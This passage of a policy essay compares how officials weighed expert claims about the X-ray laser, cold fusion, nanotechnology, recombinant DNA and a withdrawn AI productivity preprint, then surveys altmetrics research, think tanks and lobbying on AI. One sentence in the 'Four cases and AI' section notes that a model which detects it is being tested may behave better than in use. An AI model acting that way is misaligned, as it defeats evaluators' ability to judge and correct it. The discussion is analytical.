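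Supporters of SDI attacked the study. The day after its release, the Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* (1987) objected that the study drew conclusions about the whole programme from beam weapons alone. Heritage, a conservative think tank, had lent its offices to the group that lobbied Reagan in 1982. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos, the other main weapons design laboratory, published a 70-page critique and then debated ten technical points with the study's chairmen in Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987), *Debate on APS directed energy weapons study*. Physics Today reported that Kumar Patel conceded that one section needed a clearer heading, and judged that many of Canavan's other objections came from different assumptions rather than faulty physics. The exchange was better argued than anything the White House had heard in 1983, but by then Congress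 had been funding the programme for years.

Bloembergen and colleagues were right to be cautious. The government cancelled the last planned X-ray laser test in 1992, and nobody has built the weapon. A faster check was possible. A sceptical background paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment appeared in April 1984, but by then SDI had its own director and budget.

### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton told a press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases far more energy than any chemical reaction, but it normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. Pons and Fleischmann had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium. They said the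 cell gave off about four times as much energy as they put in.

Both were established chemists, and their university supported them. Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask* recounts that the news appeared in the *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* before any scientific journal had published the work. The two men had also sent a paper to *Nature*, but when its editor asked for more details, they said they were too busy and withdrew it. Other laboratories therefore had to guess at the details. Some scientists worked out the size of the cell from newspaper photographs, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began each day by going through the rumours.

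Utah's legislature approved $5 million about two weeks after the press conference. Only three members voted against it, and the governor quoted scripture on the dangers of hesitation. But the legislators also took precautions. Deseret News' *Fusion funds Utah Legislature OKs 5 million to further breakthrough research* reports that the law forbade any spending until independent experiments had confirmed the result, and required a deadline after which unspent money would return to the state. Senators also added two members of the public to the council that would control the money, in case its scientists and business developers were too eager.

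Congress moved just as quickly. On 6 April a House subcommittee voted to shift $5 million from conventional fusion research to cold fusion, though the full committee later refused. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology published the transcript of a 26 April hearing as *Recent Developments in Fusion Energy Research* (1989). At the hearing, the chairman said the country might be on the threshold of a new era, and the university's president suggested that Congress provide $25 million to $40 million towards a $100 million institute. One member, James Scheuer of New York, complained that a wish to protect future profits seemed to have mattered more than peer review. The witnesses included fusion scientists from other laboratories who were qualified to doubt the claim, but most of the members' opening statements read like congratulations.

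Meanwhile, most attempts to replicate the experiment were failing. Groups in several countries reported neutrons or excess heat, usually in brief bursts, but Los Alamos, Livermore, Yale, the California Institute of Technology and hundreds of others found nothing. Physicists could also test the claim by looking for the products of fusion. Any known fusion reaction producing one watt of heat would also produce about a trillion atoms of tritium or helium every second, and radiation that instruments could easily detect. Pons and Fleischmann had reported about a billion times too few neutrons for the heat they claimed.

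The federal review began because President George H. W. Bush wanted to know why cold fusion was attracting so much attention. The nuclear chemist Glenn Seaborg briefed him, admitted that he was baffled and advised the energy secretary to appoint a panel. Its 23 members visited laboratories, read published and private reports and held five public meetings. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), which the full board approved on 8 November, found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would yield useful energy or that the reported heat came from a nuclear process. The panel recommended against special funding or research centres, but was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments. At the urging of co-chairman Norman Ramsey, it added that it could not disprove every claim, because believers could always say that a failed experiment had lacked some unknown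 ingredient.

The review of cold fusion took seven and a half months from the press conference, compared with four years for beam weapons. The equipment was cheap, many laboratories already had it, and researchers knew from established theory what number to look for. Still, the panel estimated that Americans had spent tens of millions of dollars on the experiments.

Utah's safeguard still failed. The panel's draft was already negative in July 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*. That month the state's council voted unanimously to release $4.5 million, subject to a final review of the university's budget, according to the same paper's *Tentative OK for Cold Fusion Funds*. The council's purpose was to develop fusion technology, so it was a poor judge of whether the technology existed. *Brophy optimistic that fusion institute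 will lure investors* (Deseret News, 1989) reports that in October the university's vice-president for research told legislators he expected 10 to 20 companies or private participants to invest within the fiscal year. A National Science Foundation panel had just given the researchers some encouragement, so the official advice was not all negative.

The National Cold Fusion Institute attracted little private money. A state audit letter, the Utah Legislature's *Fusion/Energy Council* (1993), found that the institute had spent nearly $4.4 million, of which $90,516 came from private contributions. Lawyers at nine firms had received about $1 million more, mostly from the state, and none of the $5 million was left to return. The institute closed on 30 June 1991. By then the university's president had resigned over an "anonymous" $500,000 donation to the institute that had come from university funds,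 according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Epitaph Written to Cold-Fusion Follies*. The chairman of the state council later called the announcement a "complete violation of the scientific process", but said he thought the state's money had not been poorly spent, according to Deseret News's *State fusion official lambastes U. procedure*.

Supporters of cold fusion asked for a second federal review in 2003. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) reached much the same conclusions as the first review, and neither found convincing evidence for cold fusion.

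### Nanotechnology

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people would one day build "assemblers", machines far smaller than a living cell that could put molecules together one piece at a time. An assembler that could copy itself could produce a swarm, which could then manufacture almost anything cheaply. Drexler also warned that if self-copying machines escaped and could feed on living matter, they might multiply until they had consumed it all, an outcome that became known as "grey goo".

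The warning reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* magazine. Joy argued that self-replication made nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and that people should give up some lines of research. He was eminent in computing, but his account of nanotechnology came largely from Drexler. Like the surgeon in Brown and Michael's interviews, he was an expert who had moved into a neighbouring field.

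Officials had mostly acted on nanotechnology's promise. President Bill Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and in December 2003 George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion over four years. Most of the money went to chemistry, electronics and materials research that did not depend on assemblers, although Drexler had partly inspired the talk of a new industrial revolution. Nanotechnology is therefore a less clear case of premature action than cold fusion, because the research would probably have been worth funding even if Drexler had been wrong about everything.

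The technical argument took place mainly in magazines. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel prize in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible for two reasons. A machine would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and the fingers would be too fat to fit. The atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes, which build proteins in every living cell, show that molecular machines can assemble complicated products.

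They argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would press reactive molecules together mechanically, without water. Smalley thought this ignored how chemical reactions happen, and accused Drexler of frightening children. Both made serious points, but neither had an experiment that could settle the dispute, and both had a stake in the outcome. Drexler had founded an institute to promote his vision. Smalley was a leading advocate of federal nanotechnology funding, and fears of grey goo might have harmed that funding.

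Britain conducted the first proper review of nanotechnology. In June 2003, after newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about the technology, the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine it. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, published on 29 July 2004, found no evidence that self-replicating machines were possible in the foreseeable future. It advised regulators to focus instead on manufactured nanoparticles, some of them already in products, which might be toxic in ways that larger particles of the same substance were not. The academies recommended treating them as new chemicals and avoiding their release into the environment until more was known.

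The review rejected the original warning and moved attention to a danger that toxicologists could measure. Anyone who shares Nordmann's objection to "if and then" reasoning would hope for this kind of result. However, a good review did not guarantee a good response from the government, whose own Council for Science and Technology criticised it in 2007 for spending too little on the toxicology that the academies had called for. Drexler had also changed his emphasis by then. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need free-roaming, self-copying machines, and that deliberate misuse deserved more concern than an accident.

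Congress had asked for an American review in the 2003 law, and the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published it in 2006 as *A Matter of Size*. Its committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of Drexler's kind of manufacturing, so the question of feasibility was still open twenty years after his book. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experimental demonstrations.

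### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Berg postponed the experiment after a colleague asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped.

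In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines. The signatories acknowledged that they had no evidence of harm, but argued that the possibility was serious enough to justify a short delay. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause.

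About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The precautions were physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do. NIH turned the principles into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, and made following them a condition of its grants.

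To test these fears, a team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* at a maximum-containment laboratory in Maryland and exposed mice to the bacteria. They reported in 1979 that the viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. NIH had already relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, and relaxed them much further over the next few years, until most routine experiments needed little special containment. Berg and Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, wrote in 1995 that the research had produced no documented hazard to public health. Some of the early fears were evidently too strong. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon came to see the alarm as a mistake.

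A precaution can be reasonable when the risk is unknown, even if it later turns out to be unnecessary. The recombinant DNA moratorium was narrow and imposed little burden, and the scientists who proposed it asked for evidence that could end it. NIH could later relax the rules without persuading Congress because they were guidelines. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none.

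The process had a serious weakness, though, because the people who judged the danger were largely the people who wanted to do the experiments. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and to lift it. Berg later acknowledged that the organisers of Asilomar had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, and he thought this narrow focus made agreement possible in a few days. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the narrow focus turned the political question of who should control a powerful technology, and for what purpose, into a technical one about containment that biologists could answer themselves. She also thought that commercial competition helped to drive the later relaxation of controls, and that its supporters found the safety evidence more reassuring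 than it was.

Both can be right, because a laboratory can answer whether a bacterium can infect a mouse but not whether anyone should alter human embryos. It would be wrong to present an answer to the first question as permission for everything else. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a wider process when Harvard University planned a new laboratory in 1976. The city paused the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to hear both sides over several months. The board let the research go ahead with a few safeguards beyond NIH's. Lay people could evidently examine a technical dispute without panicking or simply deferring to experts, as long as they had time and could question experts on both sides.

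### Four cases and AI

| | Who vouched or warned | Official action before the main review | Main review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray laser | Teller and colleagues at Livermore | Reagan launched SDI in March 1983 | APS, four years later | Nobody built the weapon |
| Cold fusion | Pons, Fleischmann and their university | Utah approved $5 million in April 1989 | Energy Research Advisory Board, under eight months after the announcement | No convincing evidence |
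| Nanotechnology | Drexler; Joy as a warner | Funding for the broader field from 2000 | British academies in 2004; National Research Council in 2006 | Replicators judged remote; nanoparticles a nearer concern |
| Recombinant DNA | Berg and ten other scientists | Almost none; scientists paused first | Asilomar after seven months; NIH guidelines after 23 | Early fears mostly too strong |

Officials could have noticed in advance how the claimants responded to outside review. Fame would not have helped them tell the good claims from the bad, since Teller and Berg were both eminent. Berg's group asked for a review and held off on experiments until it took place. Pons and Fleischmann withheld details that others needed to check their claim, and Reagan's aides avoided a review because they expected it to go against them. Resistance to review is only a rough warning sign, because an honest inventor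 may have a patent to protect and a government may have real secrets.

AI is developing faster than any of the four earlier technologies did. The APS study took 41 months from authorisation to release. If a study of GPT-4 had begun when OpenAI released the model in March 2023 and had taken as long, it would have appeared in August 2026, after several newer generations had replaced the model. Even the cold fusion panel's pace would be slow for a specific model, but a review of a lasting question, such as whether outsiders can verify a limit on computing power, would stay relevant for longer.

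Private companies also own much of the evidence about AI. Any chemistry department could build a version of the Utah cell, but only the developer of a leading AI model normally has its internal workings, training records and full test results. Outsiders can examine models that companies release for download, but these are usually not the most capable. Reviewers of the X-ray laser faced a similar restriction, because the SDI office controlled what they could publish. But Livermore worked for the government, and Congress could send auditors to read its files. Government auditors can read a private company's files only if a law allows it or the company consents.

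Finally, some of the feared hazards may not be testable in advance. Rowe and Martin could put the worrying DNA into bacteria in a secure laboratory and observe the effects on mice. The worst AI scenarios involve systems more capable than any that exist, much as grey goo involved machines that nobody had built, and a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. Warnings about AI are therefore harder to check than many of the proposed remedies. An engineer can test today whether a chip reports its location correctly, even if nobody can yet estimate the likelihood of the disaster the chip is meant to help prevent.

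## Media attention and citation in policy documents

Utah's legislators learned of cold fusion from newspapers within days, and about two weeks later they approved money for it. One episode cannot show whether press coverage generally helps research reach officials. Two large studies have looked for a pattern by counting each paper's mentions in news stories, blogs, social media and policy documents. Many of the counts come from Altmetric, a company that tracks these mentions and combines them into the Altmetric Attention Score.

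### How the Altmetric Attention Score works

Altmetric's software looks for links to a paper, or text that identifies it, and weights each mention by type. *Societal and scientific impact of policy research* (Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González, 2024) lists the main weights as 8 points for a news story, 5 for a blog post, 3 for a policy document, 3 for a Wikipedia page and 0.25 for a post on X or Facebook. Altmetric chose the weights to reflect reach, reasoning that an average newspaper story probably brings a paper more attention than an average tweet.

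Suppose ten news sites cover a paper on AI safety and people post about it 400 times on X. The stories add 80 points and the posts 100, so its attention score is about 180 before adjustments. A second paper gets no news coverage, but five government documents cite it, which gives it 15 points. Ranking the papers by score would put the first far ahead, although only the second is cited in a policy document. The second paper could score even less, because the University of Adelaide's library guide *Attention Score* lists the 3 points for policy documents as "per source", so five reports from one ministry might count only once.

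The adjustments make a score hard to reproduce. Altmetric sorts news outlets into tiers. It also rounds fractions, so one Facebook post can add a whole point while the next three add nothing. Published descriptions of the weights also differ. The Adelaide guide lists a full point for a post on Twitter (now X), which would raise the first paper's score from 180 to 480. The Scholarly Kitchen (2021), a blog about academic publishing, complained that Altmetric had changed its scoring without announcing it, and described a *Nature* paper on the coronavirus whose score did not match the published weights.

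Altmetric warns that its score measures "attention, not quality", and that not all attention is positive. A news story adds to a paper's score whether it praises the paper or exposes it as worthless. The score is also a poor tool for studying policy influence because it includes mentions in policy documents. Comparing scores with policy citations would partly compare those citations with themselves, so the two large studies counted each kind of mention separately.

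### Two studies with different answers

Dorta-González and colleagues collected 124,778 articles from 434 journals whose titles include "policy". In July 2023 they counted each article's mentions in Altmetric, and its policy citations in Altmetric and Overton, which covers many more policy documents. The average article had 2.3 policy citations in Overton and 0.6 in Altmetric, but at least half had none in either.

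Dorta-González and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with one variable while the others stay the same. Ten extra mentions in news or blogs were associated with 1.8 extra policy citations in Overton, and a hundred extra social media mentions with about 0.5. Academic citations had a tiny effect in the Altmetric data and an effect indistinguishable from zero in the Overton data. The researchers took this as a sign that policymakers and academics choose their references very differently.

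A year later, one of the three, Dorta-González (2025), examined 149,557 articles for *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* and found almost the reverse. Academic citations had by far the strongest association with policy citations. News and blog mentions still had a positive association, but mentions on X had a slightly negative one.

The table compares the two studies' results for policy citations in Altmetric. Its last three rows show standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.1 means that when a variable rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies between articles), policy citations rise by 0.1 standard deviations.

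| | Journals with "policy" in the title (2024) | Political science journals (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 124,778 | 149,557 |
| Form of the counts | Raw numbers | Logarithms |
| News and blogs | 0.089 together | News 0.057, blogs 0.054 |
| Social media | 0.030 together | X −0.040, Facebook 0.009 |
| Academic citations | 0.009 | 0.247 |

The results for news and blogs are similar in both studies, but the results for academic citations differ. Dorta-González attributes the difference to the 2025 study's more representative sample and more detailed variables. The 2024 study used journals in fields such as economics, health and the environment, while the 2025 study used journals rated by the Australian Political Studies Association. The 2025 study also separated X from Facebook and added a count of how many people had saved each article in Mendeley, a program for organising references.

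The logarithms probably mattered at least as much. In the 2024 sample, the median article had 12 academic citations and one article had 11,895, but no article had more than 110 policy citations in Altmetric. A model that uses raw numbers assigns the same effect to every extra academic citation. If the first 50 make officials more likely to notice an article and the next 10,000 make little difference, a few very highly cited articles will bring that estimated effect closer to zero. With logarithms, a rise from 10 citations to 20 counts about as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000, so those articles lose most of their influence on the estimate. Reanalysing the 2024 sample with logarithms would show how much of the disagreement they explain.

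The 2025 result may also understate the importance of news and blogs. A standardised coefficient depends partly on how much a variable varies, and academic citations vary far more than press coverage, which most articles never get (at least three quarters of the articles in the 2024 sample had no news or blog mentions). Before standardising, the 2025 model associates an article's first blog mention with about the same increase in policy citations as a doubling of its academic citations. Both increases are tiny, at roughly four policy citations per hundred articles that would otherwise have had none. The whole model accounts for about 16% of the variation in policy citations, so it leaves out most of what gets an article into a policy document.

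The association between mentions on X and policy citations was negative only when Dorta-González compared articles similar in age, academic citations, readership and news coverage. Without those controls, the correlation was positive but very weak, at 0.05. Dorta-González suggests that informal discussion on X may make findings seem less credible to policymakers, but did not ask any policymakers. The negative association may instead arise because X users prefer articles about elections and political scandals to articles about pension rules.

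Two smaller results are relevant to AI. Articles in technology policy journals received significantly fewer policy citations than articles on agriculture, whichever database was used, according to the tables in Dorta-González and colleagues' study, although its text says that policy area made no significant difference. Neither study found a significant association between policy citations and free copies in online repositories, which in the 2025 study include preprint servers. Posting a paper publicly does not seem to be enough to get officials to cite it.

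### Whether coverage causes citation

Neither study can show that press coverage led anyone in government to cite a paper. A paper describing a cheap and reliable way to detect dangerous behaviour in an AI model would interest both journalists and regulators, so it would have many news stories and many policy citations even if no regulator saw the coverage. University press offices strengthen this correlation when they promote work they expect officials to want, because those papers are more likely to be cited in policy documents even without publicity.

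The influence could also run from policy to media. A government report that relies on a paper can become news itself, and researchers may then cite the paper more often. Dorta-González and colleagues propose that news comes first, then social media, then academic citations after about six months, and policy documents last. That order is plausible, but their model cannot test it because it uses each article's total mentions, not the date of each mention. In 2025 Dorta-González warned against treating the associations as causal and called for studies that follow papers over time or use natural experiments.

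A newspaper strike in 1978 made it possible to test whether press coverage increases scientific citations. The strike stopped *The New York Times* from distributing copies for twelve weeks, but its staff kept preparing an edition for the record. David Phillips and three colleagues reported in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991 that medical studies covered by the *Times* when it was distributed normally received about 73% more citations in the following year than similar studies it had not covered. Studies that its journalists chose during the strike, when the public could not read the coverage, had no such advantage. This suggests that publicity itself increased citations, beyond any effect of journalists choosing better papers. The strike affected few articles, though, and civil servants may respond to newspapers differently from doctors and scientists. A comparable test for policy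 could look at papers that lost coverage by chance, such as those published on the day of an earthquake.

Even a causal result would not show whether officials cite work that somebody has checked. Both samples contain only articles from academic journals, so neither study compares reviewed with unreviewed work, and neither measures whether an article was right. Both mention a study by Rebecca Abbott and others of evidence reviews produced early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Few of those reviews appeared in policy documents, and their quality made no significant difference to whether they did.

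### A preprint on AI and materials discovery

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted the preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an AI tool that suggested new materials to more than a thousand scientists at an unnamed American company. The company had supposedly given the tool to some scientists before others, so Toner-Rodgers could compare the two groups. The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* lists the main reported results as 44% more new materials, 39% more patent filings and 17% more product innovations. The preprint also reported that the best scientists gained most and that many of the scientists enjoyed their work less.

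The preprint is a useful case because its unreviewed claim about AI reached officials about four months after it was posted. Unlike the extinction statement and the off switch, it did not propose a safety measure.

Press coverage came quickly. *The Wall Street Journal* ran a story in December with a photograph of Toner-Rodgers between two of his mentors, according to a later article in the same newspaper, Dugan and Lahart's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*. One of the mentors was Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize in economics. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that *Nature* and *The Atlantic* also covered the findings, and that Acemoglu and another prominent MIT economist, David Autor, praised the work.

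At least two official documents cited the preprint. The first was *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*, a three-page briefing published on 27 March 2025 by the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress. The briefing summarised three studies of AI at work and gave Toner-Rodgers's 44% figure as a finding. It did not mention that the paper was a preprint, and linked to a copy on Toner-Rodgers's own website.

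The preprint also changed the briefing's overall message. In the other two studies, of software developers and customer support agents, AI helped less experienced workers most, but Toner-Rodgers had reported larger gains for people who were already productive. The briefing therefore told Congress that the results conflicted, probably because the AI tools differed.

Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, cited the preprint five days later, on 1 April, in *The transformative power of AI* (2025), a speech at a conference on AI and the economy. She said that early studies had found the largest gains among lower-skilled workers, but that newer ones on complex tasks showed high performers benefiting most. She then predicted more inequality in the labour market. She cited the preprint for scientific research, along with two working papers, one on running a business and one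 on investing. She did not repeat the 44% figure, and her argument could still have held without the preprint, though on a narrower range of evidence.

By then Acemoglu and Autor had taken concerns about the research to MIT, which had begun a confidential review in early February. Neither the congressional analyst nor Lagarde's staff had any way of knowing about it. On 16 May 2025 MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record*, in which it said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn because Toner-Rodgers had not submitted a withdrawal request. Citing privacy law, MIT did not disclose what its review had found about him, but said that he had left the university.

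In the same statement, Acemoglu and Autor said they went public because the paper was affecting discussions and forecasts even though no journal had published it. Their concerns had helped start the review. But they had also helped make the paper credible, and the public correction came more than three months after the review began.

### What a reader could have noticed

Some warning signs were visible in the preprint itself. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a computational materials physicist, points out that the study would have required close cooperation from one of the largest research companies in the world, yet its only author, Toner-Rodgers, was a student. The physicist also asks why a company would run such a large experiment over several years and then give the student all the data. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials,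 and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025) objects that Toner-Rodgers claimed to have measured how closely the crystal structures of new materials resembled known ones, which is difficult even for materials scientists.

Both critiques appeared after the preprint was already well known. One critic, who writes The BS Detector, had seen the press coverage but had not opened the paper, because it seemed unsurprising that AI tools would make researchers more productive. Claims that match expectations can receive less scrutiny. A claim that AI had halved a laboratory's output would probably have led more people to check the data.

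Eminent economists praised the preprint, but its doubtful measurements were in materials science, outside their field. A materials scientist could have questioned them within a day, and a phone call to the company could have settled whether the experiment had happened. The usual safeguards, such as peer review, were slower. Toner-Rodgers stated on his website that *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal, had invited him to revise and resubmit the paper. If that was true, its referees had not rejected it. Referees normally trust an author's account of where data came from, so they might never have discovered the problem.

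### How the correction travelled

On the day of MIT's statement, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) removed the summary of the preprint from its briefing, added a note quoting MIT's page and reissued the briefing with two case studies. In the new version, CRS no longer reported conflicting results and told Congress that AI had boosted performance more for less experienced workers. Members or staff who had saved the March version would not have seen the change unless they checked the briefing again.

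The European Central Bank was less careful, and in July 2026 its website still had Lagarde's speech with the reference to Toner-Rodgers and no correction. A speech is partly a historical record, so there is a case for leaving the text unchanged, but a note beside the reference would have warned readers.

Such references often remain after the work they cite has been withdrawn. The Scientist's *Integrity concerns fail to slow citation of problematic papers* reports that researchers continue to cite most retracted papers as if they had never been retracted. Altmetric's score would not have revealed the problem either, because every news story that covered MIT's statement and identified the preprint would have raised the score.

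The databases might also have missed the official citations. Altmetric counts a mention only if it links to a journal, a repository or a standard identifier, or if the software recognises the paper from the text. The congressional briefing linked to a personal website, and Lagarde's footnote gave only an author, a title and a date. Overton also has difficulty with papers that exist only on arXiv. If Altmetric had counted both documents, they would have added 6 points to the preprint's score, less than a single news story adds.

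## Who carries proposals to officials, and how officials weigh them

An analyst at the Congressional Research Service selected Toner-Rodgers's preprint and summarized it briefly for Congress. Officials often learn about research this way, and they rarely have time to read the original. A proposal's progress therefore depends on who passes it on and what officials do with the version they receive.

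### Think tanks

Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, used Overton to gather about 2 million American policy documents published from 1998 to 2021 by more than 200 think tanks and 100 government bodies. The documents that government bodies cited usually came from other parts of government if they contained no references to science, but most often from think tanks if they cited at least one scientific publication. This pattern was especially strong in Congress.

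Much of the science behind American policy documents therefore seems to come second-hand. The test for "science-based" is lenient, since one reference is enough. Kim and colleagues also traced only who cited whom, so a think tank that misread the research would count the same as one that described it accurately.

Committees in both chambers of Congress cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. Left-leaning think tanks also cited one another roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and right-leaning think tanks cited one another more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. Documents that drew on science were less divided along ideological lines, mainly because both sides cited institutions that Kim and colleagues class as non-ideological, such as the RAND Corporation. Science may not be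 the cause, because researchers may write more about subjects on which the parties disagree less.

This suggests that a proposal benefits from the support of a think tank close to the majority party, but can lose that advantage if an election changes the majority. It is less clear how far this applies to AI, because the documents end in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and opinions about AI risk do not follow party lines neatly.

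### Scientists whom officials already cite

Intergovernmental organisations, such as the United Nations and the World Bank, are also more likely to cite scientists whose work they have cited before. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, studied 230,737 papers that these organisations cited between 2015 and 2023. The organisations had directly cited only 0.71% of all papers published since 2015, but a paper's chance of being cited rose above 10% if one of its authors already had eight or more papers cited in this way.

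In climate modelling, 258 people, or 0.62% of the scientists cited in policy documents, produced 30% of the cited work. Asatani and colleagues tested whether this group simply worked on more useful subjects by pairing 2,450 of its papers with papers by other scientists on almost identical topics. Policy documents had cited 50.1% of the group's papers and 28.1% of the others. The researchers think professional standing and closeness to policymakers explain much of the gap.

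The gap probably overstates the effect of reputation. Matching papers by topic does not correct for differences in their quality, which can be large. The researchers also identified the influential scientists by counting their policy citations, so the group's high citation rate partly reflects how it was selected. And 97 of the 258 scientists had written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports are among the citing documents.

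Influence was more dispersed in data science and AI, where 3.5% of scientists produced 30% of the cited work and the leading authors did not form a close network. This may encourage newcomers with good AI proposals, but officials also have less information for deciding whom to trust, which probably leaves more of the choice to intermediaries.

Research on AI often reaches a policy document through another policy document. A national AI strategy might cite a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which cites a preprint. In *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and more than 1.6 million links between them and research articles. They found that these indirect routes were important and that intergovernmental organisations were the main go-betweens. Research from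 the European Union mostly served those organisations and the EU itself, while American research supported policymaking at home and abroad.

When a national strategy cites a preprint indirectly, through an OECD report, it is harder to notice if nobody has checked the preprint's technical claims, because the strategy's drafter sees the OECD's name and may never open the preprint.

### Fellowships, funders and lobbyists

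Some organisations train people to put ideas into a form officials can use. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington non-profit, runs an AI safety policy fellowship that drew more than 3,700 applicants, according to its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). One fellowship memo concerns an executive order that sets up secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the tests and also decides which models exceed the threshold. The memo proposes that federally funded research centres, such as one run by the non-profit MITRE, do the testing, while the director keeps the final decision.

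An official could do much more with the memo than with a blog post making the same suggestion. The memo names the contracting rule that would allow the arrangement and the department that should pay, and it suggests a first-year budget of roughly $30 million to $75 million. Its evidence that the plan would work is mostly precedent, including a federal scheme in which accredited outsiders check the security of cloud services. Looking for dangerous abilities in a new AI model may be much harder than checking a cloud service against a published standard, but a policy memo can reach an official with that question unresolved.

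Philanthropists fund much of this work. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. In late 2023, Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND staff had helped draft President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Even if RAND is non-ideological in the usual left-right sense, officials cannot infer from that whether a funder's interests affected which questions its staff studied.

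Companies can reach officials more directly, through lobbying. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, counted more than 450 organisations lobbying the US federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. Trade associations also argue on companies' behalf. Tran and colleagues found that, in comments of equal length on proposed federal rules, these associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. A regulator may therefore get a general complaint from a company and the legal case for it from the company's trade association.

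Industry money also pays for campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a group opposed to strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Anyone who says "the industry" wants a particular law should therefore specify which companies.

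### The charge that extinction warnings serve industry

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry comes to dominate the bodies meant to oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. The paper adds that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

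In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a version of this argument about warnings of extinction. He compares AI executives with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953. The tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead talk about future catastrophe, which makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

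His evidence is mostly about timing. The warnings multiplied in 2023, while European governments were negotiating the AI Act. Von der Leyen echoed the extinction statement that September and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that companies had helped to write. Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, raised a related worry that the language of safety would make harmful systems look respectable.

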